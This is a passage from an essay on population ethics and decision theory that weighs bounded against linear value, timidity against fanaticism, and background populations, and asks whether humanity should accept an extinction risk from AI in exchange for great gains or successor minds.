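| 2 | 0.001% | 8% |

The results table in Growiec and Prettner gives the middle limit as 0.0028, which their running text once misprints as 0.0028 per cent.

Curvature alone does not explain such low limits. The paper sets utility to zero at a subsistence level of consumption, and its results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that amount. The number looks like a yearly income in dollars, which would put subsistence at a dollar a year. At a curvature of 2, people already have all but 1/47,000 of the maximum possible utility. A year of life would then be worth about 47,000 years' consumption, or nearly $2 billion at Jones's figure for American consumption, which is far more than anyone's behaviour suggests.

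The correction matters in practice. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) cites a survey of AI researchers in which the median estimate of the existential risk from AI was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the question. A limit of 0.001 per cent would rule out the gamble on almost anyone's estimate, whereas a limit of 8 per cent would allow it if the risk is 5 per cent but not if it is 10 per cent.

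Growiec and Prettner also consider an AI that serves people well at first but is certain to cause extinction later. At a curvature of 1.5, their planner accepts this only if humanity survives for at least 196 years first. This is the same limit as before, because at a 3 per cent discount rate, everything after year 196 carries 0.28 per cent of the weight of the whole future. Someone who thinks people born in two centuries matter as much as people today should not accept either version of the result.

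At a curvature of 1, a lower discount rate makes the planner more willing to risk extinction, because the distant benefits of fast growth are unbounded. When the rate falls from 3 to 0.2 per cent, the acceptable risk of immediate extinction rises from 45 to 88 per cent. At a curvature of 1.5, the same change lowers the acceptable risk from 0.28 to 0.08 per cent. Caring about the long term can therefore support either caution or risk-taking, depending on whether there is a limit to how much wealth can benefit people.

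### Making the gamble safer

A planner can accept a large extinction risk to get AI and still place a high value on reducing that risk. In Growiec and Prettner's model, a planner with a curvature of 1 would accept a 45 per cent risk if the only alternative were to give up AI. The same planner would give up 87.5 per cent of the world's consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10 per cent risk from an AI that somebody was going to build anyway.

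Jones asks how much to spend on safety in that situation, counting only people already alive. At $10 million per life, removing a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each American, which is more than a year's output per person. The right amount to spend is lower because safety work may not succeed. In Jones's main case, the risk is 1 per cent, safety work could remove at most half of it, and spending a full year's output would achieve half of that maximum reduction. The best policy is still to spend about 16 per cent of output each year for ten years. Across a wide range of assumptions, the average is over 8 per cent. The argument does not assume that the value of the future is bounded, and it assumes almost nothing about how good a vast future would be.

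*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a slower approach, in which a company first devotes all its computing power to safety research and then follows its original development plan. Computing power keeps growing during the wait, so the plan later takes a smaller share of it and leaves more for safety. In Gan's main example, the delay reduces the risk of catastrophe from 75 to 8 per cent, and customers lose 13 per cent of the value they would have got from AI services over five years. The 75 per cent is a forecasting group's judgement. Gan doesn't convert the risk and the lost services into a common measure, but a trade that favourable would be worth making on any of the curves here.

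The simpler models also assume that stopping development carries no risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, object that if a dangerous technology already exists, further development can lower the risk by bringing solutions sooner and by making people richer and so more willing to pay for safety. The growth rate with the least total risk is therefore usually above zero. Diminishing returns to consumption give the rich more reason to avoid a new danger, but they also mean that growth can increase spending on removing an existing one.

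### How far the evidence reaches

Growiec and Prettner prefer a utility curvature above 1 because most studies of individual behaviour find values in that range. They warn that nobody knows whether the same value applies to how humanity should weigh extinction. In the standard formula, one parameter sets both how evenly people want to spread consumption over time and how much risk they will take, although these are different attitudes. Estimates from gambles also mix the diminishing value of wealth with pure risk aversion.

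The most important results also depend on levels of wealth far outside the observed range. Jones notes that Americans today are about 50 times as rich as people in the least developed countries, but these results depend on what would happen if people became thousands of times richer, or infinitely rich. Two planners can agree about the value of an American's life today, yet the one with a curvature of 1 would accept almost any risk for infinite wealth, while the one with a curvature of 2 would accept no more than 7 per cent. What people now pay for safety can't show which planner is right, because nobody has experienced such high consumption.

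Even a perfect estimate would describe only what consumption does for one person, and AI successors could differ from us mainly in number. Population cancels out of Jones's equations only because it is the same with or without AI. If success brought infinite wealth and a thousand times as many people, the required chance of success at a curvature of 2 would fall from 93 per cent to about 0.09 per cent. With 10 billion times as many people, it would fall to about 1 in 10 billion, as it does when value is linear. For the planner to reject such a gamble, the value of additional people would also have to level off.

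The models of Jones and of Growiec and Prettner also count only human welfare. If an AI killed everyone and then built a civilization of happy artificial minds, the planners in these models would treat it as a total loss. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), by Catalini, Hui and Wu, makes this choice explicit with a weight, *λ*, on the utility of artificial agents. On what they call the Parasite View, *λ* is 0, and anything the agents consume for themselves is waste. On the Successor View, *λ* is 1, and it would be acceptable for human consumption to fall to zero if the agents' civilization had enough utility to compensate.

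Setting *λ* at 0 means rejecting the successor gamble without any calculation. A value of 1 requires an estimate of how much welfare artificial minds would get from their resources, which can't be inferred from data on what Americans pay for safety.

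## Dependence on past and distant lives

The thresholds for bounded value have so far assumed an empty universe, in which a failed gamble leaves a total of zero. But bounded total utilitarianism applies *f* to the total wellbeing of everyone who ever lives, including past people and animals and any creatures on distant planets. The lives that a choice cannot affect are its background population. If they already contain a lot of good, each new unit of wellbeing adds less value, because *f* flattens as total wellbeing rises.

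Suppose that a world with *x* units of wellbeing has value *x*/(*x* + 1). A secure human future would add one unit, while a gamble on successors has a 40 per cent chance of adding so many that value approaches 1. Starting from zero, the secure future is better, with a value of 0.5 against an expected value of about 0.4. Now suppose that a hundred billion people, as happy as those of utopia, lived long ago in another galaxy, so the world already contains one unit. The secure future then raises value from 0.50 to 0.67, a gain of 0.17. The gamble offers a 40 per cent chance of gaining almost 0.50, an expected gain of about 0.20. The gamble is now better, although nothing about humans or their successors has changed.

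This violates separability, the principle that which option is better does not depend on lives the choice leaves unaffected. In *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, Tarsney and Thomas (2024) define separability for outcomes that are certain, requiring that a population that is better than another remain better when the same people are added to both. Linear value always meets this condition. The Average View does not, because a new person with welfare 5 raises the average if everyone else is at 1 and lowers it if everyone else is at 10. Bounded total utilitarianism also meets the condition, and violates separability only when the options are gambles.

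### Why ancient history seems irrelevant

MacAskill and Assadi think it seems absurd that the value of ancient societies or alien civilizations could affect what it is best to do today. In *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, Beckstead (2013) imagines world leaders who decide, mostly for the sake of future generations, that a system for deflecting asteroids is well worth its cost. Scientists then discover that people from a now unreachable region of space planted life on Earth, and that a great many of those people had wonderful lives. If value has a ceiling, the leaders may have to conclude that protecting the Earth matters far less than they thought. Altruists would also have good reason to spend a lot on cosmology to find out how much good the universe already contains.

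A defender can reply that a crowded universe reduces the value of all our options by the same proportion, so their ranking stays the same. Beckstead points out that the reduction still changes how we should weigh helping others against our own interests. Many people think we may give our own interests some extra weight, but not an unlimited amount. If distant civilizations make helping the poor less valuable, while our own lives matter to us as much as ever, it could become permissible to ignore the poor because the universe is large.

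Beckstead also tests diminishing value within a single civilization's history. In one case, humanity has lasted a billion years and can settle one last planet for another billion years. In another, it has already lasted 100 trillion years and has the same opportunity. Settling the planet seems more important in the first case, as diminishing value implies. Beckstead suspects that people are wrongly judging by proportions. He cites an experiment in which participants preferred saving 4,500 refugees in a camp of 11,000 to saving 4,500 in a camp of 250,000.

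Whatever explains that intuition, a low ceiling implies something much more extreme. If each billion years contains one unit of good, the colony founded after 100 trillion years adds only about a ten-billionth of the ceiling on the curve *x*/(*x* + 1). Beckstead finds it even harder to believe that a further 10^80 years of flourishing would add practically nothing. One could let the ceiling rise with how long a civilization could flourish, but then a history that ends after 100 trillion years would be worse if its people could have continued for longer, even if everything that actually happened was the same.

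Risk also poses a problem near the ceiling, where a new colony could add almost no value but a plague could still make its people miserable. Settling it could therefore be a mistake even if its prospects were excellent. This problem is milder, but remains, if value is concave without a ceiling. Beckstead imagines a 90 per cent chance of a period of quality 100 and a 10 per cent chance of one of quality −100. If past flourishing has cut the value of further good by 95 per cent but left the badness of suffering unchanged, the expected value is 4.5 − 10 = −5.5, which is worse than a period of neutral quality.

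### Lives in another galaxy

Beckstead and Thomas allow that modest violations of separability might be acceptable, but they describe a case where the violation is extreme. The table below gives a numerical version, using the curve 1 − *e*^(−*x*). An event with a 50 per cent chance would lead to 28 units of happy people in another galaxy, whatever we do. We can do nothing, create 28 units here if a separate event with a 1-in-2-trillion chance occurs, or create as many happy people here as we like if the 50 per cent event occurs.

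| Option | If the 50% event occurs | If the 1-in-2-trillion event occurs | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 28 far away | 0 | 0 |
| Long shot | 28 far away | 28 here | 0 |
| Even chance | 28 far away, and any number here | 0 | 0 |

The long shot has the higher expected value, even though the even chance is a trillion times more likely to create people here and can create far more of them. The 28 distant units bring the world within a trillionth of the ceiling, so creating more people when those units exist adds almost no value. If the other galaxy were certain to be empty, the even chance would have a much higher expected value. On *x*/(*x* + 1), which approaches its ceiling more slowly, the same reversal requires a trillion distant units.

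Beckstead and Thomas show that some case like this exists for every theory they call timid. A timid theory sometimes rules out accepting a slightly lower chance of a payoff, however much larger the payoff becomes. Every theory that ranks options by expected value and puts a ceiling on value is timid. A defender can choose a curve that makes the cases rarer but can't eliminate them.

### How a background can remove caution

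Ignoring distant lives may be a mistake in the other direction too, because a large enough background can make a bounded theory recommend the same gambles as a linear one. Let *B* be the total wellbeing in the background and *N* the good that successful successors would create, which is 10 billion units in the running example. The gamble is better if

*p > [f(B + 1) − f(B)] / [f(B + N) − f(B)]*

On the curve *x*/(*x* + 1), adding *s* units to the background raises value by *s* / [(*B* + 1)(*B* + *s* + 1)]. Putting *s* = 1 in the numerator and *s* = *N* in the denominator gives a threshold of

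*(B + N + 1) / [N(B + 2)]*

When *B* is large, this is approximately 1/*B* + 1/*N*. A larger background therefore lowers the threshold towards 1/*N*, the threshold for linear value.

On the curve 1 − *e*^(−*x*), adding *s* units to a background of *B* raises value by *e*^(−*B*) × (1 − *e*^(−*s*)). The threshold is the ratio of the gain from 1 unit to the gain from *N* units, so *e*^(−*B*) cancels. The threshold is therefore (1 − *e*^(−1)) / (1 − *e*^(−*N*)), or about 63 per cent when *N* is large, whatever the background. Among smooth rising curves, only straight lines and exponentials have this property.

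| Background wellbeing, in units | Threshold on *x*/(*x* + 1) | Threshold on 1 − *e*^(−*x*) | Threshold on tanh *x* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 63% | 76% |
| 1 | 33% | 63% | 85% |
| 100 | 1% | 63% | 86% |
| 1 million | 1 in a million | 63% | 86% |
| 1 trillion | about 1 in 10 billion | 63% | 86% |

In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi argue more generally that, in a universe full of aliens, someone with a bounded axiology should act much like someone with a linear one. They reason that we could make only a small difference to such a universe, and that concave curves are almost straight over small changes. Their conclusion holds for *x*/(*x* + 1) but not for tanh, the curve they use as their example, where a large background raises the threshold from 76 to 86 per cent.

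The inference fails because a curve is nearly linear only over changes that are small compared with the distance over which it bends, not merely small compared with the whole universe. On *x*/(*x* + 1), that distance grows with the background, so after *B* units the slope takes roughly another *B* units to fall to a quarter of its value. On 1 − *e*^(−*x*), the slope falls by 63 per cent with every further unit, however many came before. Both curves are nearly linear over a thousandth of a unit, or a hundred million lives, but the exponential curve is not nearly linear over a choice between 1 unit and 10 billion, whatever happens in other galaxies.

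The case for caution thus depends on the shape of the curve far above utopia. The intuition that utopia has about half the value of the best future doesn't determine that shape, because both *x*/(*x* + 1) and a suitably scaled exponential fit it. Choosing the exponential preserves caution but gives more extreme results about other galaxies and very late colonies. With the exponential, after 100,000 units of good, the next unit would add less than 10^(−43,000) of the ceiling.

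Even the exponential curve keeps its 63 per cent threshold only if the background is the same whether the gamble would succeed or fail. Suppose that success depends on whether artificial minds can have experiences. Artificial civilizations elsewhere may also be full of happy minds if they can, but contain no wellbeing if they can't. If these distant minds add five units to the background only when our gamble would succeed, the threshold rises to 99.6 per cent. On *x*/(*x* + 1), adding a million units only when the gamble would succeed raises the threshold from 50 per cent to almost 100, whereas adding a million units in either case lowers it to one in a million.

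### What Tarsney and Thomas prove

Tarsney and Thomas study the effect of a large background on the Average View, variable value views and several egalitarian theories. They prove that many of these converge with additive views, on which each person contributes a separate amount to a sum. One such view is critical-level utilitarianism, which counts each person's welfare minus a fixed level *c*:

*V = (w₁ − c) + (w₂ − c) + … + (wₙ − c)*

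Convergence means that if the additive view ranks one of two populations higher, the original view does too once the background population is large enough. How large it must be depends on the two populations. The theorems don't cover pairs that the additive view ranks equally.

| Original view | View it converges with | Condition on the background |
|---|---|---|
| Average View | Critical-level utilitarianism, with *c* equal to average background welfare | Fixed average welfare |
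| Variable value views | The same | Fixed average welfare |
| Total or average welfare with a penalty for inequality | An additive view, usually prioritarian | Fixed distribution of welfare |
| Rank-discounting with weights that level off above zero | Total View | Fixed distribution, with someone at least as badly off as anyone the choice affects |
| Asheim and Zuber's rank-discounting | Critical-level leximin, which gives absolute priority to the worse off | Fixed distribution, with lives above, below and between the welfare levels at stake |

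The result for inequality penalties requires the penalty to change smoothly with the distribution of welfare. The additive view is then prioritarian in a broad sense if neither helping someone nor transferring welfare from a better-off person to a worse-off one ever makes the world worse. In every row except the last, the relative sizes of differences in value also converge, so the original view and its additive counterpart come to agree about the expected value of gambles with finitely many outcomes, provided the background is certain to be large enough.

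Tarsney and Thomas also give a formula for how large the background must be under the Average View. Suppose one population has 10^21 successors with a welfare of 1, and the other has a hundred billion humans with a welfare of 2. Without a background, the human population is better because its average is higher. The successor population is better if the background has an average welfare of zero and contains slightly more than a hundred billion lives, which is roughly how many humans have already lived. The smaller human population then raises the overall average by less.

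Convergence with Asheim and Zuber's view means that, in some circumstances, adding one excellent life, just below the best in the background, makes the world so much worse that no number of even better lives could make up for it. Tarsney and Thomas call this the Snobbish Conclusion and describe it as "crazy". The view also does not directly support the idea that more successors are better, because the critical level is the highest welfare in the background.

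Tarsney and Thomas do not apply their theorems to bounded total utilitarianism, but a lemma in their proofs provides a test. A view converges with an additive one if, as the background grows, the value that new people add to it, multiplied by a factor that depends only on its size *B*, approaches a quantity that adds up across groups of people. On *x*/(*x* + 1), the value of *s* new units multiplied by *B*² approaches *s*, so it passes. On 1 − *e*^(−*x*), multiplying by *e*^*B* gives 1 − *e*^(−*s*), which is not additive because two units count for less than twice as much as one.

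### How large and how happy is the background?

Tarsney and Thomas are confident that the background population is much larger than the present human population. They assume that at least 10^11 wild mammals have been alive at all times since the extinction of the dinosaurs, and that a tenth of them died each year. Over 66 million years, this gives 6.6 × 10^17 mammals. A similar calculation for all vertebrates over 500 million years gives 5 × 10^20.

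They are much less confident about aliens. The whole universe seems to be at least a hundred times larger than the part we could reach, so if life arises independently in many places, at least 99 per cent of that life is beyond our influence. A hundred unreachable civilizations as good as the successful successors would contain a trillion units of wellbeing, which would lower the threshold on *x*/(*x* + 1) to about 1 in 10 billion.

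Average welfare is even harder to estimate. Most background lives may belong to small animals that die young, in which case Tarsney and Thomas expect the average to be close to zero and perhaps negative. For a bounded total utilitarian, lives with zero welfare add nothing to *B*, so the threshold stays at 50 per cent however many there are. But on the variable value formula *a* × *n*/(*n* + 1), counting lives in hundreds of billions, the past mammals would lower the threshold from 50 per cent to about 1 in 6.6 million, because they bring down the average that both humans and successors would raise.

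One could give animals less weight. If each mammal counts as a fiftieth of a person, a weight that the philosopher Shelly Kagan suggests for mice, the total is still about 10^16. Weighting by both lifespan and the number of neurons in the cortex reduces it to around 10^13, and the threshold on the variable value view would then be 1 per cent. Tarsney and Thomas also object that such weights seem to conflict with giving everyone equal consideration.

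If animal lives are bad overall, bounded total utilitarianism no longer supports caution either. Suppose that value is proportional to wellbeing below zero, and that the background contains a million units more suffering than happiness. The secure human future then reduces the deficit by one unit, while successful successors remove all of it, so the threshold is about one in a million. Switching to an exponential curve above zero doesn't change this result.

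Distant civilizations might instead be much happier than humans or their successors. The critical level would then be higher than the welfare of either. Under average and variable value views, each new happy human or successor life would make the world worse if the background population were large enough. Successful successors would therefore be worse than extinction, because they would add so many of these lives.

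Tarsney and Thomas illustrate the practical effect with the Average View. In their example, the present generation has 10^10 people with a welfare of 1, and there is an even chance that a future of 10^17 people with a welfare of 2 will be lost. With no background population, the present generation should give up about two billionths of its welfare to reduce the risk of catastrophe by one in a billion. With 10^20 background lives at a welfare of zero, it should give up about 2 per cent. The Average View then values survival almost exactly as an additive theory does, although it seemed to give little weight to the size of the future.

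### Counting only the future

A cautious person could avoid these results by applying the curve only to lives that her choices might affect, or only to humanity's future. This would bring the threshold on *x*/(*x* + 1) back to 50 per cent. It would also make ancient societies irrelevant, which fits the common intuition that the happiness of ancient Egyptians has no bearing on today's decisions.

Beckstead objects that such a rule gives the wrong answer about which worlds are better. Suppose one world has great happiness within our reach and far more suffering beyond it, while another has great suffering within our reach and far more happiness beyond it. The second is surely better, but a theory that ignores everything beyond our reach ranks it lower. One could use the restriction to make choices but not to judge worlds. Tarsney and Thomas reply that this abandons the appealing idea that we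 have reason to make the world as a whole better. It is hard to explain why an act that improves our own region but makes the world worse should count as doing good.

Ignoring the past can also lead people at different times to work against each other, as Tarsney and Thomas show for the Average View. The same conflict arises when value follows the curve *x*/(*x* + 1). Suppose humanity is sure to enjoy one unit of good over the next million years, and will then choose between one further unit and a gamble with a 40 per cent chance of 10 billion. People today count the first unit, so they favour the gamble if its chance of success is above 33 per cent, and they want their descendants to take it. When the choice arrives, the first unit is in the past, so the descendants ignore it. They require a chance above 50 per cent and refuse the gamble, even though they have learned nothing new and accept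 the same theory. An exponential curve avoids this conflict because the earlier units cancel out of the comparison.

The restriction may not remove the whole background either. Most choices barely change how many wild animals there will be at each level of welfare over the next century. Tarsney and Thomas estimate that these animals include at least 10^12 mammals and 10^14 vertebrates. This background matters less for the successor gamble than for ordinary choices, because successors that took over the Earth could affect nearly all of those animals.

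### Valuing the difference we make

A related approach is to value the difference one makes. *On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022) compares the outcome of an act with the outcome of doing nothing. If we apply *f* to each total and then subtract, the difference is *f*(*B* + *s*) − *f*(*B*), which still depends on the background. To remove the background, we have to subtract first and then apply *f* to the *s* units we add. The threshold then stays at 50 per cent for the curve *x*/(*x* + 1), but *f* now expresses aversion to risk in one's own contribution.

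Greaves and colleagues argue that this attitude conflicts with benevolence, which they understand as wanting the world to be better. It can favour options that are plainly worse for the world. Suppose a distant galaxy will contain one unit of good if a fair coin lands tails and none if it lands heads. One option adds 1 unit here either way, so the world's total is 2 on tails and 1 on heads. Another adds 0.1 units on tails and 2.1 on heads, so the total is 1.1 or 2.1. The second option is better for the world, since its two possible totals are equally likely and each is 0.1 higher than its counterpart under the first. Yet if we value our own contribution *x* at *x*/(*x* + 1), the first option has an expected value of 0.50 and the second 0.38.

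The attitude can also be self-defeating when many people share it. Imagine a thousand isolated civilizations, each choosing between one guaranteed unit and an independent 40 per cent chance of 10 billion. Each refuses the gamble because its threshold is 50 per cent, and together they produce a thousand units. If all of them had gambled, about 400 would have succeeded, producing roughly 4 trillion units, and the chance of all of them failing would have been less than 1 in 10^200. Every civilization would agree that the gambles offered the world as a whole better prospects.

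An online essay, *Better difference-making views*, proposes several repairs. One is to sort the possible totals from worst to best before subtracting, so it no longer matters which coin result goes with which total. In the galaxy example, doing nothing gives totals of 0 and 1. One option adds 1 to each sorted total and the other adds 1.1, so the better option is preferred. But sorting makes distant lives relevant again. If the distant total is uncertain by far more than our gamble could add, the sorted totals shift by close to the gamble's average gain, which restores the linear verdict.

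Difference-making views need to specify what counts as doing nothing. The calculation that gives 50 per cent uses a world with neither humans nor successors as the default. But if doing nothing means that humanity carries on, the secure human future is the more natural default. Relative to that default, keeping the human future makes no difference, failure loses one unit and success gains almost 10 billion. If the curve treats losses and gains symmetrically, the threshold is 33 per cent. The essay also considers treating each option in turn as the default, so that inaction has no special status.

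## Refusing small risks for enormous gains

A ceiling on value leads to strange choices even if the rest of the universe is empty. Beckstead and Thomas show this with a story about a dying woman. God gives her a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for one that gives ten years but has only a 99.9 per cent chance of working. She accepts, and he keeps offering trades that each multiply the years by ten and cut the probability by 0.1 per cent. After 50,000 trades she holds a ticket for 10^50,000 years that has less than one chance in 10^21 of working, and she dies that night.

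Each trade looked excellent, but making all of them meant giving up a certain year of life for almost certain death. One could reject the later trades by saying that a person can have enough of life, but this reply is much harder to defend when other people's lives are at stake. In a version summarised by the Global Priorities Institute, each ticket saves ten times as many lives as the one before, so the same reply would imply that the later rescues hardly matter.

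### Timid, reckless or non-transitive

Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory for ranking gambles has at least one of three unattractive features:

- A timid theory, as before, sometimes refuses a slightly lower chance of any larger payoff.
- A reckless theory gives up any sure payoff, however good, for an arbitrarily tiny chance of a large enough one.
- A non-transitive theory can rank A above B and B above C without ranking A above C.

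The proof follows the devil's method.

1. Start with any sure payoff, such as the secure human future, and pick any tiny probability, such as one in a million.
2. If the theory is not timid, a large enough increase in the payoff can always make up for a slight cut in its probability. Suppose that a cut of 0.1 per cent counts as slight.
3. Make the cut, increase the payoff by enough to compensate, and repeat. After 13,809 rounds the probability is below one in a million, and each gamble is better than the one before.
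4. If the ranking is transitive, the last gamble is better than the sure payoff. The theory is therefore reckless.

Someone who ranks options by expected value will be timid if value has a ceiling. Suppose the ceiling is 1 and a payoff worth 0.999 has probability *p*, so its expected value is 0.999*p*. If the probability falls by 0.1 per cent, to 0.999*p*, even a payoff at the ceiling has an expected value of only 0.999*p*, so no increase in the payoff is worth the cut in probability. If value has no ceiling, some payoff is worth more than a million times as much as the secure human future, and the same person would prefer a one-in-a-million chance of it to having that future for certain.

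An agent whose value function is concave but has no ceiling is just as reckless as one whose value function is linear, but it requires larger prizes. On the square-root curve, a one-in-a-million chance of a prize beats the secure human future once the prize exceeds a trillion units of good. On the curve ln(1 + *x*), the prize must exceed about 10^301,030 units.

Suppose the devil starts with the secure human future and multiplies its size by ten with each trade. On the bounded curve *x*/(*x* + 1), the chooser accepts three trades and stops with a 99.7 per cent chance of a thousand units. On the logarithmic curve, she accepts 999 trades, which leaves her a 37 per cent chance of surviving. Like the demon with the dice, the devil could keep the logarithmic chooser betting by raising the prizes faster.

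The online essay *Puzzles for Some* questions the demand for a ranking. Its author would draw balls from an urn to decide when to stop trading, without claiming that the last ticket accepted was better than the next one. A commenter objects that taking a fixed number of tickets would give the same protection with less uncertainty, though it would still be puzzling why anyone should stop at that number rather than one later. A ceiling on value at least explains why the fourth trade is worse than the third.

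### The costs of being timid

Our intuitions about the devil's later trades may be unreliable because the probabilities are tiny. Beckstead and Thomas therefore describe a choice that depends on a fair coin. One option gives 10^10 years of happy life on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The other gives 10^80 happy years on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. If the value of 10^10 happy years is already close enough to the ceiling, the extra years add less value than the extra second takes away, so the first option is better under a timid theory of this kind.

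The same thing happens with whole civilizations. Suppose a coin flip decides whether successors flourish or humans keep common-sense utopia, with its hundred billion people. One plan gives the successors 10^10 units of good on heads. A second gives them 10^80, but on tails the human utopia has 41 fewer people. If the value function is *x*/(*x* + 1), the second plan is worse, because the gain on heads adds one ten-billionth of the maximum value, while losing 41 people on tails reduces value by slightly more.

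A defender of timidity may reply that a small drop in the chance of something wonderful is a serious loss. Beckstead and Thomas answer with a raffle. A machine will save 1,000 lives if the golden ticket comes up, which has a 10 per cent chance. An engineer can modify the machine to save 10,000, but it will then malfunction one time in a hundred and save only 999. Another modification raises the usual number to 100,000 and lowers the number saved in a malfunction to 998.

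Each modification looks like an obvious improvement, since the gain is 99 times as likely as the loss and the loss is a single life. But after a thousand of them, the machine saves 10^1003 people with a probability of 9.9 per cent and nobody otherwise. A theory that ranks the original 10 per cent chance of saving 1,000 above this must reject at least one modification. If the value of saving *x* lives is *x*/(*x* + 10), the chooser rejects the sixth, which would save a billion people instead of a hundred million, but only 994 instead of 995 in a malfunction. She would reject it no matter how many people it saved when it worked. That curve has an absurdly low ceiling, but with a higher one the same problem arises at larger numbers.

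One could avoid recklessness without a ceiling on value by ignoring very unlikely results. The most workable version, which Beckstead and Thomas call tail discounting, ignores the best and worst results of a gamble, up to some small probability, except to break ties. It gives sensible answers about the coin. Near its cutoff, however, it implies that a chance of creating 10^80 lives is no better than a very slightly higher chance of creating one. It also offers little protection against the successor gamble. With a cutoff of 0.001 per cent and linear value, a one-in-a-thousand chance of success still counts in full, so the chooser takes the gamble.

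### Long shots that a ceiling encourages

A ceiling on value can make remote possibilities dominate people's decisions, even though people often want a ceiling to prevent this. Beckstead and Thomas describe such a case, which they call "lingering doubt". The citizens of a utopia have good records of an equally happy past, but they can't rule out that some earlier generation forged them to hide a terrible history. They can choose either to modestly benefit everyone alive if the records are honest, or to benefit only a few people if the records are fake.

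Suppose the world contains a million units of good if the records are honest and only one if they are fake, and the chance of forgery is one in a million. The first policy adds a whole unit and the second a thousandth of a unit. With the value function *x*/(*x* + 1), the second is worth about 250 times as much, because extra good has almost no value in a world that already has a million units. The citizens should therefore bet on the conspiracy theory. This is partly the familiar problem that the ranking of choices depends on lives none of them can affect, but here it makes a bounded theory favour a policy that is very unlikely to help.

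In *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Tarsney (2023) proves that no reasonable theory can always prefer a sure benefit to a small increase in the probability of a much better outcome. Suppose someone always prefers the sure benefit when the increase is one in a thousand. Imagine a thousand equally likely ways the world could go, each containing 1,001 of these benefits. She can give up all 1,001 original benefits in the first possibility in exchange for one more benefit in each of the thousand, and by her own rule she accepts. She then makes the same trade for each of the other possibilities in turn. At the end, every possibility contains 1,000 benefits, so she is certain to be worse off than when she started, even though she preferred to make each trade.

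Bounded value avoids this circle by sometimes giving great weight to a tiny change in probability. Suppose a civilization already has 10 billion units of good, and the value of *x* units is *x*/(*x* + 1). Further growth could add at most a ten-billionth of the maximum value, so removing a one-in-a-billion risk of extinction would be worth more than any amount of growth. Tarsney gives a more ordinary example, in which someone who expects humanity to have a very good future prefers a tiny reduction in extinction risk to saving a life. Bounded value can therefore make people as preoccupied with remote chances of losing a very good future as they might otherwise be with remote chances of gaining one, though it stops them from staking everything on such a gain.

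### The costs of being reckless

The best-known problem for unbounded value is the St Petersburg gamble. Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. The prize is worth 2 if heads comes on the first toss, 4 on the second, 8 on the third, and so on. Each possible result adds 1 to the expected value (half of 2, a quarter of 4, an eighth of 8), so the total is infinite.

The gamble is therefore better than any prize it can pay. Whatever a player won, even a million, they would gladly swap it for another go. That would make the second go a better gamble than the first all along, which is impossible because the two are identical.

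This conflicts with a principle that seems almost undeniable: if one gamble is better than every possible result of another, it is the better gamble. Beckstead and Thomas show that all reckless theories, including those that reject expected value, face a version of this conflict.

1. Take any payoff. On a reckless theory, there is a second payoff so large that a 1/2 chance of it is better than the first for certain. There is then a third such that a 1/4 chance of it is better than the second for certain, and so on.
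2. Build a gamble that gives a 1/2 chance of the second payoff, a 1/4 chance of the third, and so on.
3. A gamble that turns out at least as well as another whatever happens is at least as good. The new gamble is therefore at least as good as a 1/4 chance of the third payoff alone, which is better than the second payoff for certain. The same reasoning applies to every later payoff.
4. The gamble is thus better than each of its own results, and by the first principle it would be better than itself.

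A reckless theory with a transitive ranking has to give up either that principle or the one in step 3, while the usual timid theories can keep both. A logarithmic curve doesn't solve the problem, because prizes of roughly *e*^2, *e*^4 and *e*^8 units of good recreate the original gamble. Limiting the available prizes helps more. If no prize can exceed 10^36, the gamble has a value of about 120, which is still remarkably high for something that pays 2 half the time, but is less than many of the possible prizes.

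If a tiny chance of some finite payoff is better than a sure good, the same chance of an infinite payoff must be better still. A reckless chooser therefore prefers any chance of infinite value, however small, to any finite good. Beckstead and Thomas imagine descendants who have reached the limits of technology and are almost sure that infinite value is impossible. These descendants can build a utopia or spend their resources looking for a way to create infinite value. If they are reckless, they will probably keep looking, even as each failure makes success less likely.

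In practice, seeking infinite value might lead to familiar choices, since a flourishing civilization is more likely to find it than a dead one. But the reasons would be bizarre. The main reason not to smoke would be the chance of living until someone discovers how to make life infinitely good, and lung cancer would be a minor consideration. The chance of an even better human life, or of billions of happy artificial ones, would hardly matter to whether we should gamble on AI successors. That decision would depend entirely on whether humans or successors were more likely to get infinite value, and nobody knows which is more likely.

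Better mathematics of infinity may not remove the difficulty. *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) uses hyperreal numbers, which distinguish larger and smaller infinities, to value infinite options. It assigns the St Petersburg gamble a "decidedly low infinite value", but even that is greater than every finite prize, so the gamble is still valued above all of its possible results. The paper acknowledges that the preference for tiny chances of infinite value remains a challenge. It suggests that the solution probably does not lie in the treatment of infinity, because similar problems arise with large finite values.

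### Wilkinson's defence of tiny chances

Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* accepts recklessness, which it calls "fanaticism", because the alternatives seem worse. In the paper's main example, a donor can spend $2,000 in one of two ways. One would certainly save a person from malaria. The other would fund research into computing with positronium, an exotic form of matter that may be common in the very distant future. There is a tiny chance that this research, and only this research, would allow infinitely many blissful lives. Wilkinson concludes that funding the research is better, however small the chance.

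Part of the defence is that people reason badly about small probabilities. Jurors in one experiment were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false positive rate of 1 in 100 as with a rate of 1 in a million. In another study, many people considered an operation with a 1 per cent chance of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk. If people round small chances down to zero, their horror at long shots is weak evidence against taking them. This casts some doubt on MacAskill and Assadi's intuition about staking utopia on a 0.1 per cent chance, because that is well within the range where people make this mistake. It casts less doubt on a refusal to stake utopia on a 10 or 30 per cent chance.

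Wilkinson also argues that the ranking of two gambles shouldn't change when all the values in them are multiplied by the same factor. The bounded function *x*/(*x* + 1) violates this principle. It ranks a 90 per cent chance of 2 units of good above 1 unit for certain, by 0.60 to 0.50, but if both amounts are multiplied by a hundred, it ranks the certain option higher, by 0.99 to 0.90. This is a problem for someone who thinks value is linear but applies a bounded utility curve because she dislikes risk. Someone who thinks value itself levels off has a good reply. She rejects the Total View, which Wilkinson assumes, and denies that the second pair is a scaled-up copy of the first, since she thinks 200 units are barely better than 100.

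Wilkinson thinks another argument, about the ancient Indus Valley, is the strongest. It is aimed at people who reject long shots but also think that a known amount of good in the past should never affect today's choices.

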